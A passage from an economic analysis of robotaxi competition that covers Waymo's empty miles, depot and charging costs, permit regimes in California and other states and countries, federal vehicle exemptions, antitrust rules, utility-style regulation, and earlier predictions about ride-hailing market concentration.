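The share of miles spent driving to pickups fell slowly but steadily, as the theory of density predicts. The average time between a drop-off and the next ride also fell, to about 18 minutes. But the share of miles driven while repositioning or awaiting a request showed no clear trend. Some of this driving is hard to avoid at any fleet size, because morning commuters mostly travel in one direction.

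| Period | Empty miles per ride |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 5.1 |
| End of 2025 | 2.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 2.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 3.9 |

The 2026 figures follow from Hubbard's data. In one quarter, Waymo lost nearly half of the improvement it had made in more than two years.

So a bigger fleet may not be more efficient. Density rises only if an operator adds cars and riders faster than it adds territory, and a leader expanding quickly into new suburbs may add territory faster. Human-driven services have many more riders than Waymo, yet Abdelhalim cites an older estimate that more than 40% of their miles are also empty.

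One poor quarter doesn't show that size has no benefits. Waymo might have done worse with a smaller fleet, and no rival was selling driverless rides in California at the time to compare it with.

### What do the extra empty miles cost?

Suppose a robotaxi costs $20,000 a year, which is what a $100,000 car costs if it lasts five years, and drives 60,000 miles. That is close to the recent pace of Waymo's California cars. The cost per passenger mile is the yearly cost divided by the miles with someone aboard:

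41.1% empty: $20,000 / (60,000 × 0.589) ≈ $0.57

47.9% empty: $20,000 / (60,000 × 0.521) ≈ $0.64

The increase is 13%, or about 31 cents on California's average ride of 4.25 miles.

The calculation assumes that empty miles replace miles with passengers. If the car instead carries the same passengers and drives more between rides, its yearly cost is still spread over 35,340 passenger miles, and the operator pays only for the extra electricity and wear. At 20 cents per extra mile, that adds about 4 cents per passenger mile instead of 7. An operator could also lower its share of empty miles by parking idle cars, without carrying more riders, so that share is an imperfect measure of efficiency.

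The car accounts for only a small part of today's costs. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026), the source of BCG's estimates of launch costs, puts the initial cost of a robotaxi service at around $5 to $10 per kilometre and forecasts a fall to about 80 cents in the United States by 2035. It attributes the fall to both larger fleets and better technology without separating the two, so the forecast doesn't show how much a leader would gain from size alone.

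BCG puts the break-even point at 15,000 to 20,000 cars across 10 to 15 cities, or 1,000 to 2,000 cars per city. In September 2026, San Francisco was the only city where Waymo had that many.

### Friday night and Tuesday morning

The earlier rush-hour example showed that a car used for only a few hours a day can cost more than a human driver. To extend the comparison to a whole fleet over a week, suppose a city needs 1,000 robotaxis at the Friday night peak and only 300 on Tuesday morning. At $20,000 a year, each car costs $385 a week. The table groups the cars by how many hours a week the city needs them.

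| Cars | Busy hours per week | Cost of the car per busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| First 300 | 120 | $3.21 |
| Next 400 | 50 | $7.69 |
| Last 300 | 10 | $38.46 |

If a driver with a car will work for $25 an hour and a robotaxi costs $5 an hour to run, the robotaxi saves $20 in each busy hour. At that rate, it has to be busy for about 19 hours a week to cover its fixed cost. The last 300 cars are busy for less time than that, so human drivers are cheaper.

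Spare cars also need somewhere to park and charge. Adding $10,000 a year for depot space, as in the earlier example, raises the threshold to 29 hours a week. Even a car that cost $6,000 a year would have to be busy 15 hours a week, so cheaper cars alone might not justify owning enough of them to meet demand on Friday nights.

A larger fleet doesn't solve this problem, because its riders tend to want cars at the same times, such as Friday night. An operator can't send spare cars from Phoenix to Atlanta for the evening, but it can use some of the idle time to charge and clean them. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 200 Waymos in one depot at around 2:30 p.m. on a Wednesday. That was up to a sixth of the city's fleet, though some may have been charging or waiting for repairs.

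Waymo also left 4.5% of California requests unmet in the last quarter of 2025, or about 175,000 requests, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. The published totals don't show how many of these came at busy times.

An app that combines robotaxis with human drivers can avoid much of this cost. In the example, a small developer could put 300 cars on Uber and keep each one busy for 120 hours a week while human drivers served everyone else. If a company owned all 1,000 cars and took bookings only through its own app, each car would average 59 busy hours a week and cost $6.52 per busy hour, about twice as much as the small developer's. The small developer would have to pay Uber a commission, but it wouldn't need a large fleet to keep its cars busy.

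The arrangement works only if enough drivers stay. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber’s Conundrum* describes a simulation by Castro, Gao and Martin based on 1.1 million New York trips. An app that has already paid for its robotaxis has a reason to give them the best rides. Drivers then earn less, and some quit before there are enough robotaxis to replace them.

In the simulation, 93% of people who wanted a ride got one when the app had 13,000 human drivers. After the app switched entirely to robotaxis, it ran 9,000 and served 84%. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square and 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island. The simulation includes only trips between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays, so it doesn't test how well drivers could cover a Friday night. But drivers who lose their daytime rides will probably want more than $25 an hour to work only at peak hours.

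### Do depots, chargers and airports protect the first operator?

The first operator in a city can take the best depot sites. Eskenazi (2026) points out in *Are autonomous vehicles and San Francisco development on a collision course?* that parking robotaxis near their customers makes sense, but that the same land could hold housing. Waymo has also taken over two floors of a condominium garage in San Francisco, and the Miami Herald reports that residents complain of honking and blocked exits. A second operator may have to use a site farther from its riders, and its cars would then drive more empty miles.

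The first company to open charging sites is also the first to face complaints from neighbours. In November 2024, Waymo began charging cars at two lots in Santa Monica. Residents complained about beeping, flashing lights and traffic, and a year later the city council voted 6–0 to shut the lots overnight. In July 2026, a judge barred charging there between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., reasoning that Waymo could still offer night rides with cars charged during the day. In September, an appeal court suspended that order until it decides the appeal (Hall, 2026, *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*). If the city wins, Waymo would lose the use of its lots at night, and later operators may find it harder to open similar sites.

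Connecting a depot to the grid can also take time. If a robotaxi uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours per mile, 200 cars need about 13 megawatt-hours a day. Charging them all in eight quiet hours would take an average of 1.6 megawatts, and peak demand could be higher. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that preparing chargers, parking and service staff takes up to two years in an American city.

An operator can launch before all this work is finished. Waymo opened in San Diego on 1 September 2026. *Waymo fleet crowds San Diego chargers, straining EV access* (Hsu, 2026) reports that by early November, owners of electric cars were complaining that Waymo's robotaxis filled public fast chargers and forced them to queue. A rival could also launch using public chargers, but these can support only so many robotaxis, and local politicians had already called for tighter oversight.

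Airports control their own pickup areas and typically set terms for operators through a permit and a contract. In January 2026, Waymo listed five California airports where it could carry passengers, including San Francisco and San José but not Los Angeles International. An early permit gives an operator a head start on airport trips, but the advantage lasts long only if the airport refuses to admit other operators.

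The pace of launches gives the leader a more general advantage. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that opening an American city takes up to two years, after which an operator adds only 250 to 300 cars a year. Waymo now moves faster. *Waymo speeds across America* (Muller 2026) reports that the company began testing in San Diego with human drivers aboard in January 2026. It opened to the public there eight months later, on the same day as in Denver and Tampa. By October it was preparing about a dozen more American cities, according to Herger.

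A company that has opened 15 cities has experienced staff and tested procedures that it can use anywhere in the country. If the leader added cars at BCG's pace, a newcomer arriving two years later would face a fleet of 500 to 600, and probably a larger one at Waymo's pace. That is a serious head start, but Tesla still roughly caught up in Austin.

### Renting what a rival lacks

A contractor can give several small fleets the savings of a full depot. In the earlier example, a rival with 70 cars would pay about $28,600 per car for a depot of its own. Three such rivals sharing the site would pay about $9,500 each per car, plus the contractor's profit. (The three fleets would slightly exceed the depot's 200 spaces, but some cars are always out on the road.)

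Waymo contracts out much of this work. In Santa Monica, the charging company Voltera Power runs the lots on another company's land. Waymo has similar arrangements with Avis and Lyft. If running its own depots gave a large fleet a big cost advantage, Waymo would have less reason to share the work with companies that could also serve its rivals.

Uber could become an important source of rented depot space for those rivals. If it keeps its depots in Austin and Atlanta after the agreement with Waymo ends, it can offer other developers both the depots and access to its riders.

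Outsourcing has its own problems. Waymo, for example, complained about how Uber cleaned its cars. A contractor also needs trained technicians and spare parts for each type of robotaxi, so three fleets with different sensors are harder to maintain than one. And the leader can sign exclusive contracts or rent all the space at the best sites. A rival that finds a good depot still has to provide remote assistance for its own software, and renting the depot does little to shorten the drive from the rival's nearest idle car to a rider.

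## Do permits and national rules create local monopolies or keep rivals in?

Rules have delayed robotaxi rivals more often than they have shut them out permanently. In the American cities with only one driverless operator, the law allows a second, but other companies either haven't qualified yet or haven't tried. California's slow permits probably give Waymo an extra year or two without a rival there. The big exception is the American ban on Chinese driving software, which keeps three of the world's largest operators out of the country.

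### Four kinds of rule

Getting approval costs a company roughly the same for 100 cars as for 1,000. If a state's tests, filings and reports take up $3 million of staff time a year, they add 46 cents to each ride for a fleet of 1,000 cars and $4.57 for a fleet of 100, assuming 18 rides per car per day. This fixed cost favours the leader, but it is tiny compared with the billions that the software costs.

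Nevada requires a company to prove that it has $5 million of insurance before it tests a driverless car. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, the state originally meant this rule to keep out individuals and small firms that might test irresponsibly. The rule is not an obstacle for a company like Zoox.

Limits on fleet size can protect the leader or help its rivals, depending on how officials write them. If a city allows 1,000 robotaxis in total and gives out permits first come, first served, the leader can take all of them. New York froze the number of its taxis in 1937, so newcomers had to buy permits from existing owners, and by 2014 a single permit could sell for more than $1 million. A limit of 250 cars *per company* leaves room for rivals, because it takes at least four companies to reach the same 1,000 cars. But splitting the market also raises costs for riders. With 2,000 rides an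 hour across 100 square miles, the earlier formula puts the cost of idling, pickups and waiting at $4.76 a ride for four equal fleets and $3.00 for one.

A city can also choose its operators by tender or contract. Officials then decide how many firms operate, and a bad choice can leave the city with none. Finally, a country can exclude foreign firms. This helps every domestic operator, but mostly the one with enough cars to serve the riders the foreign firms would have carried.

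### California's two permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's driverless cars can use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they can carry passengers. According to the CPUC, a company needs the DMV's permit before it can get the CPUC's.

*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the commission's August 2026 approval, lists four of Waymo's requests. The last column shows the time between Waymo's filing and the commission's approval.

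| Territory added | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of northern and southern California | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

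The leader has one procedural advantage. A company's first application for paid driverless service goes to the commissioners themselves. To expand later, the company sends a revised passenger safety plan to the commission's staff, who only check that it meets the existing requirements. That helps explain why Waymo's second and third requests took less than two months each.

The fourth took much longer, so experience doesn't guarantee a quick answer. It covered a new vehicle, the Ojai, as well as new territory. In May, the staff asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and passenger safety during major disruptions. The whole process took almost nine months from the DMV's approval in November 2025, including the more than two months Waymo took to file.

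San Diego's public transport agency objected, arguing that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys, that the service would hurt taxis, and that cities should have a say in whether robotaxis come. The agency's taxi advisory committee added that drivers would lose their jobs. The commission's staff ruled all of this out of scope because the commission had already settled the general policy and they were reviewing only the safety plan.

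The effect on competition was also out of scope. The protest was about taxis, but the same reasoning would apply to a complaint that Waymo was becoming a monopoly. California therefore examines a robotaxi company closely for safety but hardly considers its market power. The commission could change this in its separate proceeding on robotaxi policy.

The approval lets Waymo offer rides in 18 counties, including Alameda, Marin, Napa and Sacramento, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). Waymo said it would expand gradually, and it opened in San Diego 18 days later. The number of counties is a poor measure of the service's size because, as Hubbard notes, the public data don't show where rides take place.

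None of this gives Waymo an exclusive right. Zoox or Tesla could apply for the same 18 counties now, but they would have to go through the same permit stages, and one of those is expensive. Companies in the commission's pilot programmes can carry the public but can't charge fares. A pilot with 100 cars, each making 18 rides a day that would otherwise sell for $15, would lose almost $10 million a year in fares. Amazon can afford that for Zoox, but a start-up would find it harder, particularly in a city where Waymo already charges for rides.

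*Regulating Robotaxis* reports that six companies joined at least one of the pilots in their early years, but only Cruise and Waymo applied for paid driverless service in San Francisco. The permits are probably not the main reason so few got that far, because most of the others didn't yet have good enough software. After its federal approval in 2026, Zoox still had to satisfy officials in Nevada and California before it could charge for rides (Smart Cities Dive reported that it was working with both). Within weeks it was charging in Las Vegas, but not yet in San Francisco.

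### Do lighter rules bring in more operators?

Arizona regulates robotaxis under its ride-hailing law, minus the parts that make sense only for a human driver. That law requires the state's transport department to give a permit to any company that meets the conditions. Texas had almost no requirements until 2025, when it passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation before they carry passengers without a driver. Companies get it largely by certifying that their cars meet a list of conditions, such as obeying traffic laws and coming to a safe stop if the software fails. Texan cities can't add their own rules.

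If permits create monopolies, states with light rules should have more operators per city, and at first sight they do. Seven of the eight cities in Texas and Florida with driverless service have both Waymo and Tesla, while no city in California has two companies selling driverless rides.

Phoenix has only Waymo, even though Arizona's rules are as light as any state's. Tesla got an Arizona ride-hailing permit in November 2025 but still wasn't offering driverless rides there a year later, so the law wasn't what stopped it. Atlanta, Nashville and Denver also have only one operator. The cities in Texas and Florida are alike in that Tesla decided to put its cars there. Light rules seem to have influenced where the second company went, and they let it start quickly, but they didn't attract a third company or bring the second one everywhere.

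The comparison is also weak evidence about safety. California's DMV, which has the power and the data to act, took away Cruise's permit and banned Waymo from freeways. A state that lets every operator in easily may find out later which ones it should have kept out, and a serious crash by one operator could turn the public against all of them.

### Places that are still closed

New York State still required a person behind the wheel in February 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless service outside New York City. Waymo had hoped to open in Washington, D.C., in 2026, but at the start of the year the city had no permit that would allow it to.

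These bans protect human drivers and therefore Uber and Lyft, but they could either help or hurt competition between robotaxi companies. New York is dense enough to have more room for several fleets than any other American city, so keeping it closed removes the market where small rivals would have the best chance. But a late opening also gives followers time to catch up. Only Waymo and Cruise would have been ready if New York had opened in 2023. By 2028, Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and perhaps some of Uber's partners could all start within a few months of each other, and none would have local riders built up over years.

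Opening a market late helps rivals only if they survive until it opens. A company that needs fares from New York to pay its engineers in 2026 won't benefit if the city lets all companies start on equal terms in 2028.

### Cars without steering wheels

Federal rules on how cars are built limit the size of some fleets. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. A car without a brake pedal, for example, can't easily meet a standard for brake pedals. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, for a temporary exemption, but it covers only a limited number of vehicles.

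Zoox got the first exemption from federal vehicle safety standards for a commercial robotaxi in the summer of 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says the exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. It runs until 31 July 2028 (Federal Register, 2026).

The limit of 5,000 vehicles doesn't restrict Zoox yet, since it had only 105, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). But the limit could matter a good deal later. At 2,500 vehicles a year, Zoox would take six to eight years to reach BCG's break-even fleet of 15,000 to 20,000, and it would have to keep renewing the exemption. An investor who expects Waymo to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 might not want to wait that long.

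Waymo avoids the limit because its cars keep their steering wheels and pedals. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has neither, but Tesla certified that it meets every applicable standard instead of asking for an exemption. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency wants to know how far Tesla's certification relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

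NHTSA's decision on the certification matters because Musk's strategy needs millions of Cybercabs, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains. If NHTSA accepts the certification, Tesla can build as many as it likes, and Zoox will have accepted a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year that its richer rival avoided. If NHTSA rejects it, Tesla might have to stop using the Cybercabs until it gets an exemption, and would then face the same limit. Tesla could still expand with its ordinary cars, which have steering wheels but cost more to build.

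Nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla can currently judge Tesla's case. NHTSA asked 21 questions, and the public version of Tesla's reply contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

The limit may not last. NHTSA had begun eight changes to its standards by September, including those on brake pedals, wipers, lights and mirrors, but the old standards remain in force until it finishes (Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026)). The agency expects that companies may then no longer need individual exemptions. That would most help Zoox and any newcomer that wants to design a car from scratch.

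### What Congress might change

A single national permit would spare companies from applying state by state. The main bill for passenger cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, relies on a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to use. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), states and cities couldn't prohibit a manufacturer from selling its driverless vehicles or driving systems if it had a safety case that met the bill's requirements. The bill would also expand an existing exemption for test vehicles.

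A House panel advanced the bill in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted against that draft, though she predicted that the parties would eventually agree (Smart Cities Dive (2026)). They had not agreed by June. A five-year transport bill had much more support, passing a House committee 62–2 in May. It includes the first federal rules for driverless commercial vehicles. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little (2026)) explains that those rules concern vehicles such as trucks and coaches in interstate commerce. They therefore do little for robotaxis in cities such as Phoenix.

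The robotaxi bill's leaders in the House hoped to attach it to the final transport package, which was due by 30 September. But in late July the chair of a Senate committee was already planning to extend the existing transport law to 11 December, according to Ogozalek (2026), in *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again. As of early December 2026, robotaxi companies therefore still have to plan around state law.

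A national rule might not reduce concentration. One approval costs less than twenty, and that saving matters more to a small company than to Waymo. But overriding state bans would open many cities at once, and the companies with thousands of cars on order could deploy there first. Waymo could also write the strongest safety case, because it has the most driverless miles. Whether the rule helped small companies more than large ones would depend on how much evidence officials demanded. NHTSA is funding a three-year project to help it write the first performance standards for automated driving, so a detailed national test is unlikely before 2029.

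### The wall between American and Chinese firms

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles, which communicate with outside networks, as almost all new cars do. From the 2027 model year, it bans importing or selling these cars with automated driving software from a company linked to China or Russia. A similar ban on Chinese communications hardware begins with the 2030 model year. Manufacturers under Chinese control can't sell new connected cars in the US even if they build them there.

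The rule is about who writes the software and makes the communications equipment, so it allows Waymo's Zeekr vans but keeps out the driving systems of Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide.

In China, a company needs a licence to make detailed maps, and foreign companies generally have to work with a Chinese company that holds one. Other laws restrict sending data abroad. Robotaxis record and map their surroundings as they drive, so Waymo couldn't simply ship its cars to Shanghai and train its software on the recordings in California.

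We can roughly estimate the effect from the fleet counts given earlier. If Waymo, Pony.ai, WeRide and Tesla shared one market, the concentration index would be about 2,850. With the markets separated, it is 6,300 for Waymo and Tesla in the United States and about 5,040 for Pony.ai and WeRide, or somewhat less if Baidu has a fleet of similar size. This comparison overstates the effect, because distance and local preparation would have kept many of these companies apart anyway. Still, a Chinese operator with a $30,000 car might have undercut Waymo in Phoenix, and the rule prevents that.

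The case for the rule is security. Robotaxis' cameras could send recordings to a foreign government, and whoever controls the software could stop thousands of cars at once. The Commerce Department didn't have to weigh these dangers against higher fares, and nobody knows how large either danger is.

American and Chinese companies can compete in other countries. In London, for example, Uber planned to offer cars with Baidu's software, and Waymo has prepared its own service. The barriers between the American and Chinese markets may matter less for a company's survival if enough other countries stay open to both sides, because a firm shut out of America can still spread its software costs over the Gulf, Europe and Asia.

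### City by city in China

Chinese companies also need permission from each city. Typically, a company tests with a safety driver, then carries passengers for free, then charges them, and finally removes the driver, and it needs a permit for each step. Permits often specify the districts and the number of cars allowed. Shenzhen passed the first detailed local law on driverless cars in 2022, and Beijing and Wuhan had their own by 2025.

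Local permits have not created monopolies in China's biggest cities. Pony.ai and WeRide both have strong ties to Guangzhou, where they compete with each other, and Pony.ai also runs cars in Shenzhen and Shanghai. Baidu, a Beijing company, built its largest early service in Wuhan. A mayor might want to favour a local company, which could then use income from its home city to pay for its research. But city governments seem to compete to attract robotaxi companies at least as much as they protect the ones they have.

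Separate local permits also limit the damage when something goes wrong. Apollo Go's driverless orders in Shenzhen grew quickly despite its suspension in Wuhan. Suspending a national licence might have stopped both services. Local permits don't give this protection to a company that depends on a single city.

### Britain, the European Union and Japan

Britain has tried to write the whole system into one law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and a company must take legal responsibility for how the car drives. An operator needs a licence to run cars with nobody in charge on board. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, but it brought forward a permit for passenger services so that pilots could start in 2026.

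The Act doesn't limit the number of companies. But a robotaxi service that resembles a taxi or minicab also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. That gives a British city a power that San Diego asked for and didn't get. London could use it to block robotaxis, favour one operator, or require several.

In the European Union, approval of a self-driving car is separate from permission to operate it in a given area. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for fully automated driving systems, and one national authority can test a vehicle against them for the whole union. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covered only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. National law governs where the cars can run. In Germany, for example, a regional authority has to approve each operating area.

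A limit on the number of cars of each type is one of the few rules that hold back a leader more than a follower. It constrains a company that wants 10,000 cars across Europe but not one that wants 500 in Hamburg. It also discourages any company that needs a large fleet to recover the cost of its software, so Europe could end up with several small services or hardly any.

Japan's rules give taxi companies a role in driverless services. A driverless service needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, under a law that took effect in 2023, and anyone who charges passengers also needs a taxi licence. Waymo partnered with Nihon Kotsu, a large taxi company, and the booking app GO in Tokyo. If this pattern lasts, Japanese cities could have one or two suppliers of driving software and several taxi companies competing for riders.

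### One operator or several?

A few governments have made a deliberate choice about numbers, and it's possible to see what happened next.

| Place | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai, 2021 | Promised Cruise the exclusive right to run driverless taxis until 2029 | Cruise closed before it had built a full service |
| San Francisco, 2023 | State approved Cruise and Waymo on the same day | Cruise lost its permits within three months, and Waymo continued |
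| Guangzhou | City admitted both Pony.ai and WeRide | Their busiest areas overlap, and both report that cars earn more than they cost to run |
| Singapore, 2025 | Transport authority chose two partnerships for the Punggol district | Each partnership got its own routes |

Dubai and San Francisco make the best comparison, because Cruise failed in both. Dubai had planned for up to 4,000 Cruise cars by 2030. It had to start again when General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai. San Francisco's riders had two services until they lost Cruise in October 2023, and they could soon book the other anywhere in the city.

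Eight years without competition is valuable to a company that has to spend heavily before it carries any passengers. Cruise might not have mapped Dubai if a rival could have copied its work a year later. But several Chinese companies later came to Dubai without a monopoly, which suggests that a promise of exclusivity was no longer necessary by 2025.

If a regulator admits two companies, they may not both stay, as San Francisco shows, and they may not compete. In Singapore, Grab works with WeRide, and ComfortDelGro, a taxi and bus company, works with Pony.ai, but only one of the two services may go where a resident of Punggol wants to go. The authority can compare the two services' reliability and costs, and it has a backup if one fails, but it doesn't get price competition for each ride.

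Governments come closest to creating monopolies by permit at airports and in single districts, as with Pony.ai at Shenzhen's airport. A city that admits several operators to its streets could easily miss such a case at its airport, which a different agency usually runs. Four cases are too few to prove much, but none suggests that a city gains by promising one company the whole market for years.

### What competition law can do

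In the United States, a company can legally hold a monopoly and charge what it likes if it got there by having a better product. It breaks the Sherman Act if it gains or keeps the monopoly by shutting rivals out. If Waymo became the only operator in Los Angeles because no other company's cars could drive as well, American competition law wouldn't limit its fares. European law forbids a dominant company from imposing unfair prices, though authorities seldom bring such cases.

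Exclusive contracts are easier to challenge. Courts look at how much of the market a contract closes to rivals and for how long. An exclusive agreement kept other driverless cars off Uber's app, the largest booking app in both Austin and Atlanta. But Tesla grew in Austin without Uber, and the exclusivity ends in January 2028. A court would probably want evidence that a rival had failed for lack of riders. Exclusive leases on the best depots, or an exclusive permit at a busy airport, could harm competition more, and for longer.

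Low fares are even harder to challenge in court. American courts treat a price as predatory only if it is below cost and the company is likely to recover the loss later by raising prices. Every robotaxi operator has been losing money, so prices below full cost are normal, and a judge would struggle to tell whether a low fare was meant to drive out a rival or was an ordinary start-up loss.

Antitrust regulators scrutinize mergers most closely. When companies with market shares of a and b per cent merge, the concentration index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² − (a² + b²) = 2ab. The 2023 guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100, to a level above 1,800.

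If Waymo bought a small rival, the effect on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would depend on how the market is defined. Waymo has about 87.5% of driverless miles in the United States, so buying a company with just 0.6% of that market would raise the index by more than 100 points. Waymo has only about 15% of all hired rides in San Francisco, so in that market the target would need a share of about 3.3% to have the same effect. Lawyers for the two sides would therefore argue at length over whether a human-driven Uber is a substitute for a Waymo. Singapore's competition regulator fined Grab and Uber over their ride-hailing merger in 2018.

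Merger law can't stop a market from becoming concentrated when companies fail. Argo AI and Cruise closed, which reduced the number of competitors without a rival buying either one. A failing company can sometimes even sell itself to the market leader, if it can show that there is no other buyer. An authority that wants several robotaxi companies in 2030 has to care about entry now, because blocking a merger later helps only if the leader still has rivals it could buy.

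### Rules that would make switching easier

*Regulating Robotaxis* proposes several rules for the period before anyone has a monopoly, including one on subscriptions. Suppose a leader serves a whole city and sells unlimited rides for $400 a month, while a newcomer serves only the centre. Riders who pay by the trip can use the newcomer in the centre and the leader everywhere else, but subscribers have already paid for their trips in the centre, so they have no reason to try the newcomer, however low its fares. Under the proposed rule, companies could still sell subscriptions, but riders could cancel at any time and get a refund for the unused part of the month.

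It would also require dominant operators to open their services to other companies' apps, but let smaller ones choose whether to. There is some precedent in Finland, which makes transport companies give outside apps access to their schedules and prices. The European Commission once planned something similar for the whole EU but has largely abandoned it.

Full interoperability, which helped riders in Rosaia's model of New York, requires more than showing prices. A rule would also have to specify the commission an app could take and require the operator to accept the app's bookings. If Waymo had to list its cars in other apps but could set the terms, it might add $5 to every outside booking, while an app that could set the terms might take most of the profit.

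American courts seldom order even a monopolist to deal with its rivals, so they are unlikely to impose such a duty by themselves. A legislature or regulator would have to do it, after first deciding which company is dominant. Waymo has nearly all of San Francisco's driverless rides, but Uber is much bigger if we include rides with human drivers. A rule that required Waymo to put its cars on Uber's app, but imposed no duty on Uber, could easily strengthen the more powerful company.

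If a rider's AI assistant can check every service and book the best car, as the article suggests, the rider may no longer need one app that lists them all. But each operator would still have to give the assistant access.

### Should a single operator be a utility?

Some cities will probably have only one robotaxi company regardless of the law, because they are too small or too spread out for two. Governments traditionally let a natural monopoly operate but regulate its prices, as states do with electricity networks.

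The case for a single regulated company rests partly on cost. In the thinnest market in the earlier example, two fleets cost $1.68 more per ride than one. A regulator could allow only one company and make it pass most of that saving on to riders. It could also make the company serve every district and keep spare cars for an evacuation, which a company that maximises profit wouldn't do. There is some historical evidence for this approach too. Many American cities deregulated their taxis between the 1960s and the 1980s, and *Regulating Robotaxis* cites research which found that fares rose and service got worse. Most of the large cities that deregulated later brought regulation back.

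People who have given up their cars need protection most. A company with good data could notice that a rider never refuses a fare and conclude she has no other way to travel. It could then charge her $25 for a trip that costs her neighbour $15. The article proposes rider-neutral fares, meaning that everyone who asks for the same trip under the same conditions gets the same price. The company would also report each fare to a regulator. Fares could still rise when demand is high. Publishing fares might help rivals match each other's prices without an agreement, but the article predicts that pricing software would match prices anyway.

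Controlling the *level* of fares is much riskier, as the earlier model of entry shows. With an entry cost of $25 billion and S at $400 billion, the market had room for three companies, each with a margin of 0.25 on a scale where 1 is the most that any rider would pay. Now suppose a regulator caps the margin at m. The industry's total profit is then

400 × m × (1 − m) billion dollars

With a cap of 0.10, that comes to $36 billion. One company can recover its $25 billion, but two would get $18 billion each and lose money, so the cap reduces the number of companies the market can support from three to one.

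Riders might not mind, because they would pay a margin of 0.10 instead of the 0.25 they paid with three competitors, and far less than the 0.50 an unregulated monopolist would choose. This is the strongest part of the case for a utility. But the regulator has to set the margin correctly. If it is below about 0.07, no company can recover the entry cost and there is no service. If it is above about 0.15, a second company can enter. Robotaxi costs are falling quickly and companies don't publish them, so a regulator in 2026 would have to guess the right margin.

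A protected company also has little reason to improve. If the regulator sets fares to cover costs plus a fair return, and the company cuts its costs by a dollar a ride, the regulator will soon lower fares by the same amount, leaving the company with none of the saving. Society would lose variety in approaches to safety as well as cheap rides. When there are several developers, they try different ideas, and an engineer whose manager rejects a good one can take it to a competitor. If there is only one developer, nobody may ever try that idea.

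*Regulating Robotaxis* concludes that utility regulation should be a last resort, but that legislators should give a regulator the power to set fares so that the threat of its use restrains a monopolist. This seems sensible while human drivers still provide most rides, because no company yet has the market power that a fare cap would guard against.

Small cities can also auction the right to be the only supplier for a few years to the company that offers the lowest fares, an approach the economist Harold Demsetz described in 1968. Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 that the first winner would be hard to replace, because it would own the equipment and know the business. He was writing about cable television, where the equipment is buried in the street. But a robotaxi company can drive its cars to the next city, and BCG estimates that launching in a new one costs $15–30 million, which is small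 enough for a challenger to risk. An auction every five years could therefore work fairly well for a medium-sized suburb, as long as at least two companies elsewhere are still in business to bid.

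## What happened in ride-hailing, where similar forces were at work?

Uber leads Lyft in New York, with 70–75% of their combined rides, but it lost to local rivals in China and Southeast Asia and sold its businesses there to them. In India, a company that started with motorcycle taxis has overtaken both of the old leaders. New York did not get the five or more lasting competitors that one sceptic expected in every big city. Robotaxis will probably attract fewer entrants than ride-hailing did, because each entrant needs driving software, cars and safety approval.

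### What people predicted

Investors valued Uber at $17 billion in June 2014. That month, Peterson, Ramadan and Lochhead wrote in *Uber* (2014) that the winner of a digital market often takes three-quarters of it, and that Uber was proving it could dominate city after city. *Winner Takes Most*, a post on the venture capitalist's blog AVC, listed Uber alongside Google, Amazon and Facebook.

The analyst Ben Thompson gave the most detailed argument in Stratechery's *Why Uber Fights*, published that November. He began with the loop in which riders attract drivers and drivers attract riders. He thought most riders would pick one app out of habit, since the services were so alike. He argued that drivers working for both apps wouldn't be enough to keep Lyft competitive, because a driver carrying an Uber passenger can't collect a Lyft one. He also expected business travellers to use their favourite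 app in new cities. Thompson called competition between several services "transitional" and wrote that finishing second was no better than finishing last.

Digitopoly's *Is Uber really in a fight to the death* (2014), a reply published within days, pointed out that drivers want few other drivers nearby, which makes the smaller app attractive to them. And if drivers keep both apps open and take the first request, both apps have the same cars available, so riders choose on price.

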